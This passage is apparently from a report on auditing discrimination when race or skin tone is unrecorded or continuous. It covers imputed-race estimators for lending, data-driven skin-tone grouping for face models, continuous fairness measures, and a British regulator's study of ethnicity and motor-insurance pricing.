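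The error disappears if race is unrelated to the outcome among people who share the same proxies. This holds when an algorithm decides using only information included in the proxy. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by simulating loan decisions that depended only on income and using income to predict race. In the real mortgage data, most people lived in tracts where white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, so the weighted estimator understated the gap.

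### What the data can and cannot determine

A larger sample does not solve the problem. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants in a neighbourhood are Black and 60 are white, and the lender approves 70 applicants, but no record links race to approval. The number of approved Black applicants could be anything from 10 to 40. If it is 10, the lender approves 25% of Black applicants and every white applicant, a gap of 75 points in favour of white applicants. If it is 40, the lender approves every Black applicant and half of the white applicants, a gap of 50 points in favour of Black applicants.

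Kallus and colleagues proved that this ambiguity remains unless the proxies perfectly predict either race or the outcome, or the auditor adds an assumption. They derived the narrowest possible bounds on the true gap and calculated them for a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies. The ranges always included the true gap, but they were wide and also included zero, so an auditor with only those proxies could not have said which group the lenders favoured.

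Stronger proxies give more useful bounds. The same researchers examined an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and used genetic markers to predict the race of 4,891 patients. The bounds showed that among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm recommended a high dose less often for Asian patients than for others. If a lender has only weak proxies, any single figure for the gap depends on an assumption that the lender cannot confirm from its data.

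### Correcting the estimates

McCartan and colleagues replace the assumption behind weighting with the assumption that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. Race itself can still affect the outcome, which the weighted estimator does not allow.

Suppose two surnames are equally common in one neighbourhood. People with the first have an 80% probability of being Black and an approval rate of 56%. For the second, the figures are 20% and 74%. If b and w are now the approval rates of Black and white applicants, the surnames give two equations:

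0.8b + 0.2w = 0.56

0.2b + 0.8w = 0.74

The solution is b = 0.50 and w = 0.80, a gap of 30 points. Weighting would give about 11 points and a 75% cutoff 18, so here the cutoff understates the gap. Real data contain thousands of surnames and random variation, so McCartan and colleagues fit a statistical model called BIRDiE instead of solving the equations exactly.

They tested BIRDiE on North Carolina voter records. The share registered as Democrats differed by 54.6 percentage points between White and Black voters. The most widely used BISG method estimated this gap at 24.1 points, while BIRDiE estimated it at 48.5. This is a large improvement, but the test covered party registration, not lending. The assumption about names would fail for a lender that discriminated by surname, and it could also fail for broad categories such as "Asian", in which surname reveals national origin.

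A simpler correction fits a straight line of outcomes against the probabilities and takes its slope as the gap between the groups. This can give a badly wrong estimate if neighbourhood affects outcomes directly. In the third policy above, average approval rises from 23% to 77% as the probability of belonging to the advantaged group rises from 30% to 70%. The slope implies a gap of 135 points, but a gap between two approval rates can't exceed 100 points.

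Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, deal with this by leaving out the address and predicting race from surname alone, which makes the estimates less precise. They also adjust the starting probabilities for income, because mortgage applicants are not representative of the population. In a partly simulated test with 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates fell from 10.6 percentage points with standard weighting to 2.2. An error of 10 points could turn a ratio of 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule, into a passing 0.85. But the comparison changed both the estimator and the starting probabilities, so the improvement may not come from the estimator alone.

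Auditors who doubt such assumptions can calculate how much their results depend on them. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for doing this with medical algorithms, where the concern is often how many sick patients the algorithm misses. Suppose an algorithm misses 30% of all sick patients, the weighted estimate of the miss rate for Black patients is also 30%, and 20% of sick patients are Black. If the probabilities of being Black are on average 5 points too low among the missed patients and correct among the rest, the true miss rate for Black patients is about 35%. The auditor repeats the calculation for a range of plausible errors and reports the range of results.

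The most direct remedy is to obtain the true race of some people. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues use such records to include the outcome when predicting race. If lenders refuse Black applicants more often, for example, a refusal is evidence about an applicant's race that standard BISG does not use. Including the outcome made their estimates of disparities in home loan and voter data more accurate.

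Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, use a small labelled sample to check two conditions. If members of a group do better than other people with the same probability, and outcomes rise with the probability among people of the same race, the true gap lies between the weighted estimate and the slope of the line. In tests on voting data, these bounds were up to 5.5 times narrower than those from earlier methods. The new bounds can still be very wide when neighbourhood strongly affects outcomes. For the third lending policy, they run from 22 to 135 points. The upper bound is useless, but the lower one still shows that the lender approves the advantaged group more often.

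## Can the data be used to choose better groups?

Auditors of face-analysis software can measure skin tone directly, but they still have to decide where "darker" begins. Most take the line from a scale designed for another purpose. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (Shilova, Malherbe et al., 2025) instead presents a method that searches the data for the groups whose outcomes differ most. The method finds disparities that a standard cutoff dilutes, but it can miss a small group, and a search for differences will usually find some by chance even where no real ones exist.

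### How researchers measure skin tone

Most studies start from CIELAB, a system that describes any colour with three numbers. L* is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. Researchers calculate two angles from these numbers:

- The hue angle is arctan(b*/a*). For skin, it lies between 0° (red) and 90° (yellow).
- The individual typology angle (ITA) is arctan((L* − 50)/b*), and lighter skin has a higher angle. A face with a lightness of 58 and a b* of 12 has an ITA of arctan(8/12), or about 34°.

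The ITA leaves out a*, the red component. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, recommend measuring hue as well as lightness, because two ethnic groups can have similar lightness but different hues.

A handheld sensor avoids most lighting problems because it lights the skin itself. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024) describes one that records a 7 mm² patch under two white LEDs. Photographs are less reliable. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), lighting, camera and background can shift a person's apparent skin tone by more than one step on a ten-step scale.

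Human raters also introduce errors. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), photographers tended to judge the skin in the picture, while some dermatologists tried to estimate the tone of skin under clothing or not exposed to the sun. In January 2025, the FDA, which regulates US medical devices, proposed that studies of pulse oximeters (devices that estimate blood oxygen) use both a rating scale and the ITA.

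### The standard groups

The most common categories are the six Fitzpatrick types. Thong and colleagues explain that these began as a classification of how skin reacts to the sun, from "always burns" to "never burns". The classification originally had four types, all for white people. Researchers now often assign the types from the ITA, with cutoffs at 55°, 41°, 28°, 10° and −30°, as *True to Tone?* (2026) does, and Shilova and colleagues describe the types as bands of ITA. The sociologist Ellis Monk developed a newer scale of ten shades, which Google's *A closer look at the research to help AI see more skin tones* presents as more inclusive.

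Studies that use only "lighter" and "darker" groups often divide them at a lightness of 60 or an ITA of 28°. The face in the example above, with a lightness of 58 and an ITA of 34°, is "darker" by the lightness rule and "lighter" by the ITA rule. *TrustSkin* (2025) uses three groups, with cutoffs at 37 and 67 for lightness and at 30° and 55° for the ITA, and the same face would be "medium" on both measures.

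Even with six groups, the group at one end of the scale can be too broad while the one at the other end has too few images. Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting*, tested three models that diagnose skin lesions on 1,980 images. The lightest Fitzpatrick type had 1,585 of them and the darkest only four, so one model's 25% accuracy for the darkest type means it classified one image correctly.

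Within the lightest type, accuracy fell by an estimated 20%, 12% and 10% in the three models as the ITA rose from 60° to 120°. Comparing the six types cannot show this decline. Some of it may come from the images, since an ITA above 90° requires a negative b*, which means bluish skin, and the dataset's creators had adjusted the images' brightness and hue.

### How the method chooses groups

Shilova and colleagues call their method FairGroups. For a single measure such as lightness, it works as follows:

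1. The auditor picks a yes-or-no outcome, such as a positive prediction from the software, and decides how many groups to form.
2. A program cuts the scale into many narrow intervals.
3. For every run of neighbouring intervals, the program calculates the departure, which is the rate of positive outcomes in that run minus the overall rate.
4. The program tries every way to divide the whole scale into the chosen number of runs. It scores each division by squaring each group's departure, multiplying by the group's share of the population, and adding up the results.
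5. The division with the highest score supplies the groups.

The score is the variance between groups. In the earlier insurance example with alternating surcharges, the method would choose a cutoff of 25% or 75% rather than 50%. Using the method also stops a company from picking the cutoff that makes its gap look smallest.

Shilova and colleagues also tried k-means clustering, a faster method that groups intervals with similar rates. The method ignores how many people each interval contains. It can also put distant skin tones in the same group if the rate rises and falls along the scale.

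### Why the method can miss a small group

For two groups, the score is the between-group term of the earlier variance formula:

score = π(1 − π) × gap²

Here π is the fraction of people in one of the groups. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when the groups are equal in size and about 0.02 when one group contains 2% of the population. A small group therefore needs a much larger gap to get the same score. Shilova and colleagues intended this to avoid selecting groups that stand out only because they are tiny.

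Suppose software gives positive results to 10% of the 20 people with the darkest skin, 50% of the next 480 and 65% of the 500 with the lightest skin.

| Cutoff | Rate in darker group | Rate in lighter group | Gap (percentage points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the darkest 20 people | 10% | 57.7% | 47.7 | 0.0045 |
| After the darkest 500 people | 48.4% | 65% | 16.6 | 0.0069 |

The method chooses the middle cutoff, although the gap there is about a third as large as the gap between the 20 people whom the software treats worst and everyone else. The middle cutoff puts those 20 people in a larger group, whose overall rate of 48.4% hides how they are treated. The larger gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since its z is about 4.3 despite the small group. With three groups, the method would separate these 20 people from the rest, but Shilova and colleagues leave how many groups to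 use for future work.

### Tests on simulated data

The researchers first checked whether FairGroups could recover groups they had built into the data. They simulated 50,000 people with skin tones spread evenly from 0 to 100. The probability of a positive outcome was 10% for tones from 0 to 20, 30% from 20 to 30, 50% from 30 to 55, 70% from 55 to 88 and 90% from 88 to 100.

They measured success with the Rand index, the fraction of pairs of people that two groupings either both put together or both separate. FairGroups scored 0.99 and k-means 0.97. When most people had tones near the middle of the scale, FairGroups still scored 0.97, but k-means fell to 0.80. The test was favourable because the true pattern consisted of clean steps and the researchers gave both methods the correct number of groups, five.

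### What the method found in photographs

The main experiment used 84,602 pictures of women from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. A proprietary program estimated skin tone from each picture. The researchers trained a model to predict the dataset's "Attractive" label, which they knew to be biased and chose only as an illustration, and examined its predictions for pictures not used in training. They then applied the same groups to 26,906 pictures from another collection, FFHQ.

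The table shows how much the rate of "attractive" predictions varied between groups. The standard groupings divide people at a lightness of 60, into the six Fitzpatrick bands, or at a lightness of 60 combined with a hue of 55°.

| Measure and number of groups | Standard groups on CelebA | FairGroups on CelebA | CelebA's FairGroups applied to FFHQ | FairGroups found on FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
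| Lightness, two groups | 0.045 | 0.079 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| ITA, six groups | 0.078 | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| Lightness and hue, four groups | 0.054 | 0.084 | 0.102 | 0.105 |

These figures are probably standard deviations, although Shilova and colleagues label them variances. A variance of 0.045 between two groups would require a gap of at least 42 percentage points, but the researchers describe both groups' departures as close to zero. If the figures are standard deviations, the gap is at least 9 points with the standard cutoff and at least 16 with FairGroups.

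The researchers warn that an auditor who used the standard lightness cutoff might wrongly conclude that the model does not discriminate. That would depend on how large a gap the auditor tolerates, because the sample is too large for chance to explain the 9-point gap. The rate of "attractive" predictions generally fell as skin got darker, so there was little chance for opposite disparities within a group to cancel out. The standard cutoff diluted the disparity by mixing the darkest faces with others that the model rated more favourably.

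The choice of cutoffs mattered less when there were more groups. FairGroups raised the figure by 76% for two groups but by only 18% for six. Two well-placed groups captured about as much variation as the six Fitzpatrick bands.

Adding hue revealed another disparity. One of the four standard groups had a rate close to the average, but the rate for the corresponding group from FairGroups was about 20 percentage points below it. FairGroups also showed that the model made the existing bias worse. For faces with a lightness below 43, the rate of "attractive" predictions was even further below average than the rate of "attractive" labels.

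The groups were stable across the two collections. For two groups, the Rand index between the CelebA and FFHQ versions was 0.945, so only about 3% of the FFHQ faces would change groups. However, the same trained models rated the faces in both collections, so another model or task could produce different groups. Errors in the skin-tone estimates could also affect the result. If the program judged dimly lit faces to be darker, and people found dim pictures less attractive, some of the apparent bias would come from lighting. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the researchers may not publish the estimates.

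### Correcting predictions group by group

Shilova and colleagues also used their groups to reduce the model's bias. At full strength, the correction gives the same score to people who hold the same rank in different groups. For example, a woman who scores higher than 30% of her group receives the score at that rank in a distribution shared by all groups.

They measured the remaining link between predictions and the ITA with HGR, a measure of dependence that doesn't require groups and is zero when two variables are unrelated.

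| Groups used for the correction | Accuracy | HGR |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.3% | 0.126 |
| Six Fitzpatrick bands | 78.2% | 0.095 |
| K-means | 78.3% | 0.065 |
| FairGroups | 78.1% | 0.039 |

Correction with FairGroups cut the dependence by 69%, compared with 25% for the Fitzpatrick bands, with almost the same loss of accuracy. This is probably because the correction keeps the order of scores within each group, so if a group mixes skin tones that the model treats differently, much of that difference remains. The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret because accuracy here means agreement with a biased label.

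A practical drawback of group-by-group correction is that two women with nearly identical skin tones and the same original score can receive different corrected scores if a cutoff falls between their skin tones. The correction also requires data on each person's skin tone.

### Why the groups need a second sample

A method that searches for the largest difference will exaggerate it. With N people and an overall rate r, the z value for a difference between two rates satisfies:

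z² = N × π(1 − π) × gap² / (r(1 − r))

N and r are the same at every cutoff, so when FairGroups picks the highest-scoring cutoff for two groups, it also picks the one with the largest z and the smallest p-value. Medical statisticians criticise choosing cutoffs this way. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, warned that when no difference exists, this method finds a "significant" one about 40% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A p-value of 0.002 from such a search is only as strong as a p-value of 0.05 from a cutoff chosen in advance.

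*TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, a study of a gene in brain tumours, shows the effect in real data. In one set of 104 tumours, high activity of the gene was linked to worse survival at the best cutoff, with a p-value of 0.004 that rose to 0.094 after a correction for the search. In another set of patients, high activity looked protective at the best cutoff.

This matters less in larger samples. If a search ends with two equal groups and the overall rate is 50%, the gap between them must be about 22 percentage points to meet Altman's 0.002 threshold with 200 people, but only about 1 point with 84,602. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the CelebA results. As a further check, groups chosen on CelebA captured nearly as much variation in the FFHQ pictures as groups chosen on FFHQ itself.

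Even without a search, random variation makes groups look more different than they are. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the measured variance between groups equals, on average, the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups' rates. If six groups of 50 people all have a true rate of 50%, the expected measured variance is 0.25/50 = 0.005, or a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. Their remedy includes subtracting an estimate of the average sampling variance.

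Researchers usually guard against a misleading search by finding the groups in one part of the data and testing them in another. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, showed why with simulations of 1,000 people in which no group was treated differently. A clustering program still found groups with substantial differences, but these disappeared in data the program had not used. When the researchers simulated real differences, they still detected them in the unused data, though slightly less often. They also needed a stricter significance threshold when they tested several groups.

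Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for the test, which is a problem if the worst-treated group is small. Cherian and Candès's method lets an auditor search and test on the same data because its margins of error cover every group at once, but this makes the margin for each group wider. An auditor can also avoid splitting the data by choosing the cutoff in advance. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* notes that a cutoff at the median does not introduce the bias that comes from searching for a cutoff and testing it on the same data.

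### Whether the groups mean anything

Holstege and colleagues applied their approach to an algorithm that the Dutch education agency had used to look for students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents. The algorithm scored students on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. The researchers found three clusters in 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. In the worst-affected cluster, the algorithm had classified 49% of students as high risk, compared with 14% of other students.

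This difference was real, but some difference was almost inevitable because the clusters used the same three characteristics as the algorithm's formula. The connection with ethnicity came from separate national statistics, which suggested that 41% of students in the worst-affected cluster had a non-European migration background, compared with 17% and 10% in the others. The researchers say that clusters alone cannot establish prohibited discrimination and that people with legal expertise have to assess them.

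Groups based on skin tone are closer to a protected attribute, but no one would recognise "women with a lightness below 43" as their own group. Because the cutoffs depend on the outcome, the same woman could belong to the worst-treated group for one product and a middle group for another. Shilova and colleagues see this as an advantage, since discrimination also varies from task to task. Standard categories may not suit people better. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites evidence that people with darker skin in particular find the Fitzpatrick types less inclusive than other scales.

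A court could reasonably object that finding a group by looking for bad outcomes reveals little about why those outcomes occurred. Checking the same group in a second sample addresses the possibility that they occurred by chance. The claimant would still have to connect the group to a characteristic that the law protects, as the Dutch researchers did with migration background.

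## Which tests keep the attribute continuous, and what do they miss?

An auditor can avoid choosing groups by comparing prices with the minority share itself. The kernel test of the Californian quotes does this, but it gives only a p-value, which does not show how large the differences are. Four other measures estimate their size without a cutoff. Each can miss some kinds of disparity, and estimating them from real data involves other choices that can matter as much as the choice of cutoff.

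### What each one measures

The simplest measure is the slope of the straight line that best fits prices against minority share:

slope = Cov(A, Y) / Var(A)

The slope is the change in price, in dollars, for each extra percentage point of minority share. The correlation between price and minority share is the slope rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness*, proposed the average distance between the average-outcome curve and the overall average outcome M:

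generalized demographic parity = E[ |m(A) − M| ]

This measure was designed for a model's predictions, but it works equally well for prices. DPVar, the variance of the same curve, squares the distances before averaging them.

The third measure is the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi maximal correlation, or HGR, which Shilova and colleagues used to check their corrections for skin tone:

HGR(A, Y) = the largest possible correlation between f(A) and g(Y)

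Here f and g can be any formulas that convert minority shares and prices into new scores. According to *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), the idea dates from 1935, and HGR is zero if and only if the two variables are independent. *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments* (Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui, 2019) applied HGR to continuous protected attributes to avoid threshold effects.

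In *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023) propose Generalized Disparate Impact (GeDI), which lets the auditor choose which shapes of curve between attribute and price to measure. In the version they tested, the auditor picks an order k, fits prices with a combination of a, a², …, aᵏ, and adds up the absolute values of the coefficients. At order 1, GeDI is the absolute value of the slope. If the attribute is also a yes-or-no indicator, this equals the size of the gap between the two groups' average prices.

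The table shows the first three measures for the four-band example and some variations. The calculations assume that every area is at the midpoint of its band and pays exactly that band's excess premium.

| Excess premium in the four bands (dollars) | Slope (dollars per point) | Correlation | Average distance (dollars) | HGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 60, 0, 60 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 30 | 1 |
| 60, 0, 0, 60 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 1 |
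| 0, 0, 0, 60 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 22.50 | 1 |
| 0, 20, 40, 60 | 0.80 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| 0, 0.60, 0, 0.60 | 0.0048 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1 |

All of the measures detect the alternating surcharge in the first row, which an audit with a 50% cutoff would miss. The slope fails on the second row because prices fall and then rise by the same amount, so the best straight line is flat even though half of all areas pay 60 dollars extra. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025) also lists measures that compare pairs of cases. Counting how often the area with the larger minority share pays more would also fail on the second row, because the rises and falls balance.

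GeDI of order 2 detects the pattern in the second row because a parabola fits it. On the first row, it does no better than the slope because the squared term adds nothing and only a cubic curve passes through all four averages. An auditor therefore needs some idea of the pattern before choosing the order.

HGR is 1 in every row because an area's surcharge can be worked out from its minority share. It stays at 1 when the surcharge is cut from 60 dollars to 60 cents, since it measures how predictable the surcharge is, not how large it is. HGR also falls if prices vary for unrelated reasons. If prices in the first row also varied within each band with a standard deviation of 100 dollars, the correlation between an area's price and its band's average would be 0.29. HGR could be somewhat higher, since it allows other formulas, but it would be well below 1 even though the average surcharge had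 not changed.

The measures can also rank insurers in opposite orders. Among the patterns with a top surcharge of 60 dollars, the steady rise has the steepest slope and the smallest average distance. Only the slope and the correlation show whether minority areas pay more or less. An insurer that charged minority areas less would have the same average distance and HGR as one that charged them more by the same amount.

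### Small groups and the average distance

Jiang and colleagues proved that for a yes-or-no attribute, the average distance equals 2F(1 − F) times the size of the gap. For two groups of equal size, this is half the gap, so a tolerance of 25 dollars for the gap corresponds to 12.50 dollars for the average distance.

If an insurer surcharges one-tenth of all areas, the average distance is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 times the surcharge, wherever those areas lie on the scale. The 12.50-dollar limit therefore allows a surcharge of about 69 dollars. A cutoff sweep with a 25-dollar tolerance would allow up to 137.50 dollars in the middle tenth but only 25 dollars in the top tenth. Compared with the sweep, the average distance protects areas in the middle better and areas where nearly everyone belongs to a minority worse.

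DPVar gives more weight than the average distance does to large overcharges in a few areas. If people in 1% of areas pay 600 dollars extra, the average distance is about 12 dollars, while the square root of DPVar is about 60 dollars.

### Estimating the curve

All of these figures assume that the auditor knows the true curve. In real data, few areas have exactly the same minority share, so the auditor has to combine areas with similar shares. Jiang and colleagues describe two ways to do it. One sorts areas into bands and averages each band. The other, kernel smoothing, estimates the curve at each point from a weighted average in which areas with similar shares count most:

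estimated m(a) = Σ yᵢ K((aᵢ − a)/h) / Σ K((aᵢ − a)/h)

K is a kernel like the one in the Californian test, and its width h is called the bandwidth. Jiang and colleagues proved that, as the sample grows, error shrinks faster with smoothing than with bands. Halving the mean squared error takes about 2.4 times as much data with smoothing and 2.8 times as much with bands. The proof assumes that the curve has no jumps, so it does not cover a surcharge that begins abruptly at some minority share.

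The bandwidth can hide a disparity much as a cutoff can. Suppose an auditor estimates the curve for the alternating surcharge by averaging all areas within 25 percentage points of each share. Between shares of 25% and 75%, each average includes equal numbers of areas with and without the surcharge, so the estimated curve is flat. The estimated average distance is about 6 dollars instead of 30.

A narrow bandwidth causes the opposite error and overstates the disparity. Distances above and below the average both count as positive, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling. If an auditor sorts 1,000 areas into 20 bands and prices have a standard deviation of 100 dollars, the average distance will be about 11 dollars even if minority share has no effect.

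Simulations by Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, show a similar effect for a related measure. With 100 simulated cases, estimates from bands were less accurate than those from smoothing, and the band estimates became more biased as the number of bands rose from two to four.

HGR is even more vulnerable to chance. If no two areas have the same minority share, f can map each share to that area's price, so the correlation is 1 for any insurer. Practical versions therefore restrict f and g. Mary and colleagues used smoothed estimates of the data's distribution, while *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (Grari, Ruf and colleagues, 2019) trained neural networks to search for f and g. Giuliani and colleagues object that the result then depends on technical settings that are hard to interpret, and that the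 neural-network version can produce different results on the same data.

They also object that HGR responds to differences in spread. If prices vary more in minority areas but have the same average, HGR is above zero, even though the extra variation might have an innocent explanation. This is a weakness only for an auditor who cares solely about averages. Demographic parity requires equal distributions, and of the four measures only HGR tests for that. Kong and colleagues overstate what an average distance of zero shows when they write that it means predictions are independent of the attribute.

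GeDI avoids most of these estimation problems because it is an ordinary regression with few terms, and anyone who knows the order can reproduce it. However, its higher-order values are hard to interpret because they depend on the attribute's scale and are meaningful only when compared with other values on the same scale. For the second row of the table, the order-2 value is 960 if the auditor records minority share as a fraction from 0 to 1, but about 4.8 if it is in percentage points.

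### Training models without groups

Researchers developed most of these measures to train fairer models, and experiments with training show how much is lost by thresholding first.

Giuliani and colleagues trained models to predict crime in the Communities and Crime data, limiting GeDI to 20% of the slope in the original data. With a yes-or-no race variable, GeDI for a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) was 24% on the communities used for training and 28% on others. With the Black share of the population and terms up to order 5, it was again 24% in training but 64% or 69% on other communities, depending on the form of the limit. A continuous attribute gives a model more ways to satisfy the limit on the training data without satisfying it elsewhere.

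Kong and colleagues worked on a different task, fair representation learning. An encoder converts each person's record into a list of numbers that other developers can use in their own models, and the aim is to make those models fair without knowing in advance what they will be. For each value of the protected attribute, the method compares the distribution of these lists among people with that value to the distribution among everyone. It searches a chosen family of functions for the one whose average differs most between the two distributions, then averages these largest differences over the attribute's values.

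They proved that this quantity is an upper limit on the average distance for any later model in the same family. Models outside the family have a looser limit, which depends on how closely a member of the family can approximate them. The family they chose consists mostly of smooth functions, and they say their results hold only for smooth models. The results therefore don't cover a lender's rule that approves everyone above a fixed score, because that rule is not smooth.

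Their method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and average distance than three methods that first split the attribute at its median. The tests used age in census income data and the Black share in Communities and Crime. In the income data, the three methods could not reduce the average distance below a certain level, however much accuracy they gave up. The researchers tried only one method with several groups, and its performance stopped improving at ten groups for income and three for crime.

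The method handles only one continuous attribute at a time. Smoothing becomes impractical with many, because each added attribute multiplies the number of points at which a program must estimate the curve. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* calculates that the existing program for the average distance, which uses 18 points per attribute, would need 3.57 trillion points for ten attributes. Its alternative is to train a second neural network to predict the first model's output from the protected attributes. The variance of those predictions estimates DPVar, and the first model learns to reduce it. This approach matched or improved on existing methods, but an auditor who used such a network would have to trust that it had learned how the first model's output varies with the protected attributes.

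### The "ethnicity penalty" in Britain

The largest study of insurance prices to use a continuous minority share comes from Britain, where the charity Citizens Advice began publishing evidence of an "ethnicity penalty" in 2022. Its report *Discriminatory pricing* estimated that people of colour may pay £250 a year more for car insurance than white people. It also found higher average prices in areas with large communities of colour, and raised concern that insurers treated these areas as riskier even after allowing for objective risk factors.

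In 2024 the charity analysed 20,495 people who sought debt advice and reported their ethnicity and premiums. People from minority ethnic backgrounds paid £307 more on average, after controls for gender, age, income and disability. Because the charity knew each person's ethnicity, it could compare individuals rather than areas. But it had no data on claims and did not control for location, so the £307 includes any difference in accident or theft risk between the places where people live. People who seek debt advice may also not be typical customers.

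In December 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, published *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues. The study began with 12.6 million records from insurers that held 57% of the market, covering 2019 to early 2024, and kept 6.1 million after removing unsuitable ones. The data included detailed information on risk but not customers' ethnicity, so the study matched each policy to the minority share of its local area, a census district of about 1,000 to 3,000 residents.

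To control for risk, they used the expected claims cost, which is the insurer's own forecast of what a policy will cost in claims. *Annexes for Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity* gives the fitted model, which in outline is:

log(premium) = 0.178 × minority share + 0.832 × log(expected claims cost) + other terms

Minority share runs from 0 to 1 here. The other terms cover the customer's age group, whether the area is urban, how long the customer has held the policy, whether it renews automatically, the insurer and type of policy, and an adjustment for each local area. A coefficient of 0.178 means premiums in an all-minority area would be about 19% higher than in an all-white area with the same expected claims and other characteristics.

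Barakov and colleagues converted this result into pounds for seven places. The last column of the table instead shows the coefficient applied to each place's own average premium.

| Place | Minority share | Average premium | Unexplained difference, as published | Difference implied by the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 | £4 |
| Milton Keynes | 19% | £455 | £12 | £15 |
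| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 | £20 |
| Bristol | 22% | £515 | £14 | £20 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 | £38 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 | £50 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 | £46 |

The published differences look smaller than the model implies. The model uses the logarithm of the premium, so minority share raises every premium by a percentage, which should amount to more pounds where premiums are higher. But all seven published figures match what the coefficient gives for a premium of about £349, regardless of what people in each place actually pay. The study's main finding would still hold with larger differences. The difference for Luton was almost £300 before any adjustment, so expected claims and the other factors would still account for most of it.

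The remaining difference could have causes other than discrimination. Barakov and colleagues suggest operating costs, extra charges where insurers have little data, or risks missing from the forecasts. They call their analysis descriptive rather than causal.

### What the British regression could miss

The study avoided a serious problem with cutoffs by using the minority share itself. The minority share was below 48.5% in 90% of local areas, so a 50% cutoff would have left fewer than one area in ten in the upper group. But the scarcity of such areas also affects the regression, because most of the evidence about the trend comes from areas with small minority shares. The result for the other areas depends partly on the assumption that the same trend continues.

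Barakov and colleagues acknowledge in the annexes that they "do not explicitly account for non-linearities". A straight line can therefore show a surcharge where there is none. Suppose half of all areas have a minority share of 5%, another 40% have a share of 25%, and the last 10% have a share of 65%. Insurers add £100 in the last group and nothing elsewhere. The best-fitting straight line rises by £1.42 per percentage point. Compared with an all-white area, it implies an extra £35 at a share of 25%, where nobody pays a surcharge, and £92 at 65%. A more complicated pattern could produce no slope, as in the second row of the earlier table.

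One of the study's checks suggests that a single trend is too simple. When the researchers let the effect of minority share differ between urban and rural areas, it was about 10 percentage points smaller in urban areas, a large difference compared with the overall estimate of about 18 or 19%.

The study also merged Asian, Black, mixed and other residents into one minority group, because some groups were too small in many areas for reliable estimates. Barakov and colleagues reported that an exploratory check with the groups kept separate did not change their conclusions. The policies came disproportionately from whiter areas. Based on where policyholders lived, an estimated 12.4% or so belonged to minorities, compared with 18.3% of the population in the census.

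A more basic problem is that the insurers supply the measure of risk. If their forecasts overestimate claims in minority areas, the resulting overcharge appears justified in the regression. The researchers therefore compared the forecasts with the claims that insurers paid. On average, the forecasts were too high by a roughly constant amount up to the 90th percentile of minority share, and by slightly more above it, mainly because of a few extreme values. As a percentage of expected costs, the excess fell as the minority share rose, which is some evidence against systematic overestimation in minority areas.

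The researchers could not repeat the regression with actual claims because 53% of the values were missing or zero. Averaging claims over whole areas, as ProPublica did, would handle policies that really had no claims. It would not fix the zeros that may stand for missing data, which the researchers could not tell from real zeros.

### A continuous map of Chicago

The American and British studies both treat each area as a separate unit with its own minority share. *B-Fair*, a 2026 reanalysis of the Chicago quotes in ProPublica's Illinois data, replaces the ZIP code label with a surface that varies smoothly across the city. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues did this to make the results depend less on where officials draw boundaries.

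The surface gives each location a probability, π. The method then compares pairs of insurer quotes from ZIP codes with similar accident risk. Each pair counts for more the closer its risks are and the more its π values and prices differ. The main version counts only pairs in which the place with the higher π also has the higher price. To see how large the score could be by chance, the researchers shuffled the data many times and took the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores.

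Their best single estimate of the surface gave a score of 0.0037, just under the threshold of 0.00372, and a p-value of 0.068. They then repeated the calculation with 500 plausible versions of the surface to allow for uncertainty about its shape. The average score rose to 0.0040, and the score exceeded the threshold in every version. The implied price gap rose from $32.42 to $59.25. They took this as support for ProPublica's conclusion.

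The rise may partly be an artefact of random errors in the surface. The score uses the size of the difference in π between two places, and these errors make such differences larger on average, just as chance variation inflates the average distance. A fair threshold would have to include the same errors. If the threshold came from the single best surface, scores from the 500 versions would tend to exceed it even without a stronger link between prices and minority areas.

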